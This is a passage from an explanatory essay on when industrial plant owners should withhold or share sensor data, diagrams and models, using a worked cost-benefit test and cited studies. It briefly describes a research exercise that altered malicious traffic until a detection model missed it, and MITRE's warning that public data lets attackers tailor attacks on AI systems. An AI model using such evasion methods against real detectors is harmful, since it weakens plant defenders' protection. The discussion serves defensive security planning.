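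The mistake could affect machinery in a plant. If an engineer fitted a model to the half-false archive described above, they would also get a = 0.85. If they then used that value to set a controller to cancel each deviation completely, it would leave 35% of the deviation in place at every step.

Even a few decoy records can cause problems for the data's legitimate users. A made-up patient with a rare disease could noticeably change a hospital's estimate of how common the disease is, and a legitimate AI agent looking for a working key might try a decoy and set off a false alarm. The owner therefore needs a reliable list of every decoy, and every legitimate training run has to use it to remove the decoys. The list needs as much protection as the data, because a thief who steals both can remove them as easily as the owner can.

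## Deciding what to withhold

Protecting data creates problems for the people who use it. Keeping it in separate stores slows analysis, noise added for privacy makes models less accurate, and decoys can mislead the owner's own staff. Sometimes these problems outweigh the risk that the protection removes, and the owner would do better to share the data.

### A simple test

Protection pays when

(chance of a leak) × (rise in attack success if the data leaks) × (harm) > utility lost.

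The left side is the owner's expected loss from sharing. The rise in attack success is how many percentage points a leak adds to the chance that an attack succeeds. The right side is what legitimate users lose because of the protection.

The following plant and its numbers are invented. The plant gains $400,000 a year by sending full sensor records to an outside analyst. There is a 5% chance that the records leak. A leak would raise the chance of a destructive attack by 2 percentage points, and the attack would do $200 million of harm. The expected loss is

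0.05 × 0.02 × $200,000,000 = $200,000,

so full sharing nets $200,000. The plant could send hourly averages instead, which keep 80% of the gain and halve the added risk. That nets $320,000 − $100,000 = $220,000. Withholding everything nets nothing, so the averages win by a small margin.

The best choice changes if the rise in attack success is ten times smaller or larger.

| Rise in attack success | Full records | Hourly averages | Nothing shared |
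|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | $380,000 | $310,000 | $0 |
| 2 points | $200,000 | $220,000 | $0 |
| 20 points | −$1,600,000 | −$680,000 | $0 |

Full sharing is best below 1.6 points, sharing hourly averages is best between 1.6 and 6.4, and withholding is best above 6.4. The case for hourly averages also depends on a second guess, that they halve the risk. At 2 points, they beat full sharing only if they remove more than 40% of the risk.

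The test treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $200 million as equal to a certain loss of $200,000. If losing $200 million would bankrupt a company, it might reasonably pay more than $200,000 to avoid the risk. The estimate should also include harm to the plant's neighbours, which an owner may leave out unless the law makes the company pay for it.

### Where the numbers come from

The security company Mandiant identified more than 3,000 leaks by extortion gangs in 2021. According to Cybersecurity Dive, about 1,300 came from industrial organisations, and one in seven of those, or roughly 190, exposed sensitive plant data. This count doesn't give the probability that a particular plant's data will leak, and it excludes thefts where the data was never published. An owner deciding whether to share data also needs to know how much sharing would raise the chance of a leak, since the plant's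 own archive could leak anyway.

IBM's *The Operational Technology Threat Landscape* reports that 15% of the organisations in its 2025 study of data breaches had an incident that affected their plant systems. Nearly a quarter of those reported damage to the systems or equipment, and the incidents cost $4.56 million on average. If an attack on the invented plant cost that much instead of $200 million, the expected loss from full sharing would be only $228,000 even if a leak made the attack certain, so full sharing would pay. Withholding data from an analyst this useful therefore makes sense mainly where an attack could do far more harm than an average incident.

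Nobody has measured the rise in attack success well. It depends on how likely the data is to reach someone who wants to attack this plant and can get into it, and on how much the data improves that attacker's chances. If one leak in ten reaches such an attacker, and the data raises their chance of success from 20% to 40%, the rise is 2 percentage points.

The Singapore experiments offer some evidence about the improvement, since random settings reached only nine of the 27 unsafe states that the researchers reached with a model. But they started with full access to the plant, and the number of unsafe states reached doesn't measure an attacker's chance of success. Cary and Cebul predicted that modelling a plant would reduce the number of failed attacks by advanced groups, but they didn't estimate by how much. It is even less certain how often stolen data reaches a capable saboteur, because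 destructive attacks are rare.

Instead of estimating the rise, an owner can still ask whether it could plausibly exceed the threshold, which is 6.4 points for the hypothetical plant. For a plant with mechanical safety devices and a good alarm system, an experienced engineer might confidently answer no.

### A test from 2004

US officials faced a similar decision after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when some federal agencies removed maps and other geographic data from public view. Baker, Lachman and colleagues (2004), in *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information*, a study by the research organisation RAND, proposed three filters for such data:

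- usefulness: whether it helps an attacker choose a target or plan an attack;
- uniqueness: whether the attacker could get the same information elsewhere, for instance by going to look;
- benefits and costs: whether the gain in security from restricting the data outweighs the cost to society.

In a survey of 465 federal sources, researchers picked out 629 datasets that seemed most likely to describe critical sites. Fewer than 6% looked useful to an attacker, and fewer than 1% looked both useful and unique. They found none that were essential to an attacker.

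The uniqueness filter helps with the hardest number to estimate, which is how much a leak would raise attackers' chances of success. If attackers can easily get the same information elsewhere, a leak barely helps them, and withholding the data deprives its users of it for almost no protection. For example, fishing crews need nautical charts, and withholding them would protect little because anyone can see a harbour from the shore.

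The low percentages don't mean that a plant can safely publish its sensor records. Baker and colleagues found that attackers have plenty of information for choosing a target but much less of the detailed, current information they need to plan an attack. Sensor records are the second kind, and nobody can collect them by watching the plant from outside. The study also relied on the researchers' judgement of what an attacker would find useful, and few people at the time would have thought of fitting a model to the data.

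### The dispute over open data

The American non-profit MITRE published *ATLAS*, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, in 2020 and still updates it. In the entry on datasets, MITRE warns that attackers may collect public data that the victim uses, or data representative of it, to tailor their attacks. It therefore advises organisations to limit the release of the data, algorithms and models they use in production, and of any that resemble them. It also suggests limiting the release of researchers' names and department structures if outsiders could infer technical details from them.

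PromptRiskDB's *Datasets*, a copy of the entry, lists six case studies, all exercises by researchers. In one, a team at the security company Palo Alto Networks built a model to detect malicious network traffic, using data similar to the data used for the company's own product, then altered malicious traffic until the model missed it. This supports MITRE's advice but is not evidence that criminals work this way.

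Another of the six exercises shows that withholding one item achieves little if the published ones are enough to rebuild it. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. Before OpenAI released it, researchers at Brown University replicated it from the company's published information and open-source materials.

The opposing principle is that security should not rest on secrecy. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* traces it to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 writing on military ciphers and to the mathematician Claude Shannon's maxim "The enemy knows the system". Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, call it open design. A protection mechanism should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard, rather than on attackers' ignorance of how it works. Many reviewers can then examine the design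 without weakening it.

Open design is advice on how to build a system, and it doesn't oblige an owner to publish an existing plant's records. But following it does affect the result of the test. Suppose the invented plant installs a relief valve that works without the network and cuts the harm from an attack to $20 million. Full sharing would then net $380,000, and the plant would also be safer from attackers who never see its data.

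Another argument for open data is the research that depends on it. iTrust (2025), the Singapore centre that runs the two water plants described earlier, has shared their data since 2016. Researchers from 100 countries have downloaded its datasets more than 18,000 times. As of June 2026, iTrust's *Impact of datasets* counts about 541 publications that used data from the treatment plant and 194 that used data from the distribution plant. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) says the treatment plant is popular because it is a realistic platform on which other researchers can reproduce results.

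Most of this research uses data from test plants because few companies publish their own. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, 2026) identified 83 datasets for research on industrial security and found that only 13 (15.7%) came from real operations. Only seven followed an attack from the office network into the plant. A detector that works well on test-plant data may do badly in a city's waterworks, and engineers can't find out without data from one. Withholding records therefore harms every waterworks, but that harm does not appear in the accounts of the company that withholds them.

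Open data has not guaranteed good research, however. Kampourakis and colleagues also audited how the 18 reviews behind their collection reported testing detectors. Fewer than half rigorously separated training data from test data, and only two met the requirements for reproducing the results.

The two sides often have different data in mind. The law professor Peter Swire, in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, contrasts a military base, which hides its booby traps, with a software developer, who has to reveal a lot about the code so that others will trust it and know how to use it. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises a later article in which Swire compares how much a disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. The comparison gives different answers for different datasets:

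- Records from a test plant help defenders everywhere and reveal little about any particular town's waterworks, so there is a strong case for publishing them.
- A working plant's network diagram helps an attacker and is of little use to defenders elsewhere, so the owner should keep it secret.
- A working plant's sensor records can help both, so the owner might share them only with defenders it trusts.

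Some organisations already share real records privately. The Water Tower, a research centre in the US state of Georgia, gave data from water-treatment plants to iTrust for building models that detect anomalies. Kampourakis and colleagues want agreed rules for sharing operational data, which could make such arrangements more common.

Swire also argues that secrecy works best against a first attack, and poorly where attackers can probe a defence easily and often. Secrets about a waterworks therefore last longer than secrets about a malware filter that anyone can buy. In a comment on security specialist Adam Shostack's blog, Swire conceded that it is often hard to estimate how much attackers learn from an attack.

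Even for test-plant data, iTrust's *Terms of usage of datasets* require people who request it to let the centre publish their name, their organisation and the date of the request, and to agree not to pass the data on. This gives the centre a list of who has a copy, but it would not stop an attacker who registers under a false name. These conditions are probably enough protection for data from a plant that doesn't supply a town.

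### Keys and blueprints

The owner can replace some data after a leak, such as a password, but other data describes something the owner can't easily change, such as how fast a tank fills.

ASD's ACSC advises plants to consider what data attackers already have and whether it can be changed, as default passwords can. It recommends that plants that change these passwords also record and investigate failed logins, so that they can detect anyone trying the old ones. It treats the loss of engineering knowledge more seriously. It compares an attacker who understands in depth how a plant works to one who is already inside an office network, and recommends a similar response.

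A leak often contains both credentials and blueprints. Mandiant examined leaks that included a hydroelectric producer's list of passwords and user privileges, and ITPro's *One in seven ransomware extortion attacks leak critical OT data* also mentions network addresses and diagrams. A company can change its passwords in a day and its addresses with more effort, but a network diagram stays accurate until someone rebuilds the network. An owner can remove passwords before sharing a dataset, so the harder decisions are about blueprints such as network diagrams.

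Owners can sometimes deliberately make a thief's blueprint out of date. In the simple plant from earlier sections, a thief who had only the readings learned that 0.3 of a deviation remains after each step. That fraction depends partly on the controller, which subtracts 0.9 times the deviation. If the owner changes 0.9 to 0.7, the fraction becomes 0.5, and a strict enough alarm would catch readings forged using 0.3. However, the plant would take longer to settle after a disturbance, and the change would not affect a thief who also has the commands.

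People can't easily change their voice or face after an attacker copies them. A stolen machine-learning model is easier to replace, because its owner can train a new version. But if the training data stays the same, the new version will learn many of the same patterns, and some attacks prepared on the old one will still work.

### When to release

Data about a plant loses value slowly, as the plant changes. ASD's ACSC expects engineering data to stay the same for at least five years and possibly for 20 or more. Redmondmag's *1 in 7 Ransomware Attacks Expose Critical Enterprise Information* (2022) quotes Mandiant's estimate that plant systems last 20 to 30 years, so a leak can help attackers for decades. A model fitted to the plant's sensor readings can stay accurate for as long if the equipment keeps behaving the same way.

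Old data can remain useful to a thief after the equipment changes. Suppose stolen records show that a pump moving 50 cubic metres an hour filled a tank in two hours, so the tank holds 100 cubic metres. If the plant then installs a pump rated at 80 cubic metres an hour, a thief who finds the new pump's data sheet can work out that the tank now fills in an hour and a quarter.

The longer data stays useful, the more chances it has to leak. In the worked example, the total chance of a leak was 5%. If the analyst instead keeps the records for 20 years, with a 5% chance of a leak each year, the total chance is 64%. If the records stay equally useful to an attacker, the expected loss from sharing them rises from $200,000 to about $2.6 million, far more than the $400,000 gain. How long the analyst keeps the data can therefore matter more than how well they guard it in any one year. A contract can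 require deletion, but as Notion found with its supplier Fireworks, a customer can't easily check that it has happened.

An owner can release withheld records later but can't recall them once they are out, which is a reason to wait when better evidence may be coming. Suppose the owner of the invented plant thinks the rise in attack success is equally likely to be 0.2 points or 20. Sharing full records now would lose $610,000 on average, and sharing hourly averages would lose $185,000. If a year's study could settle the question, waiting would avoid those losses and leave an even chance of earning $380,000 a year afterwards. If no better evidence is coming, waiting has no such benefit, and the owner has to decide on a guess.

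A cautious owner should start with coarse data rather than a short sample of detailed data, because four days of second-by-second records were enough to model the Singapore treatment plant. An owner who starts with hourly averages can add detail later if the analyst shows that it is worth the risk.

Delay can also make publication safer. Once a plant has closed and is about to be demolished, its owner can give researchers the complete records, provided the company doesn't run another plant built to the same design. Researchers who test detectors rarely need this year's readings, so they lose little by waiting. Delay doesn't work for an analyst who needs current records to predict next month's pump failures.
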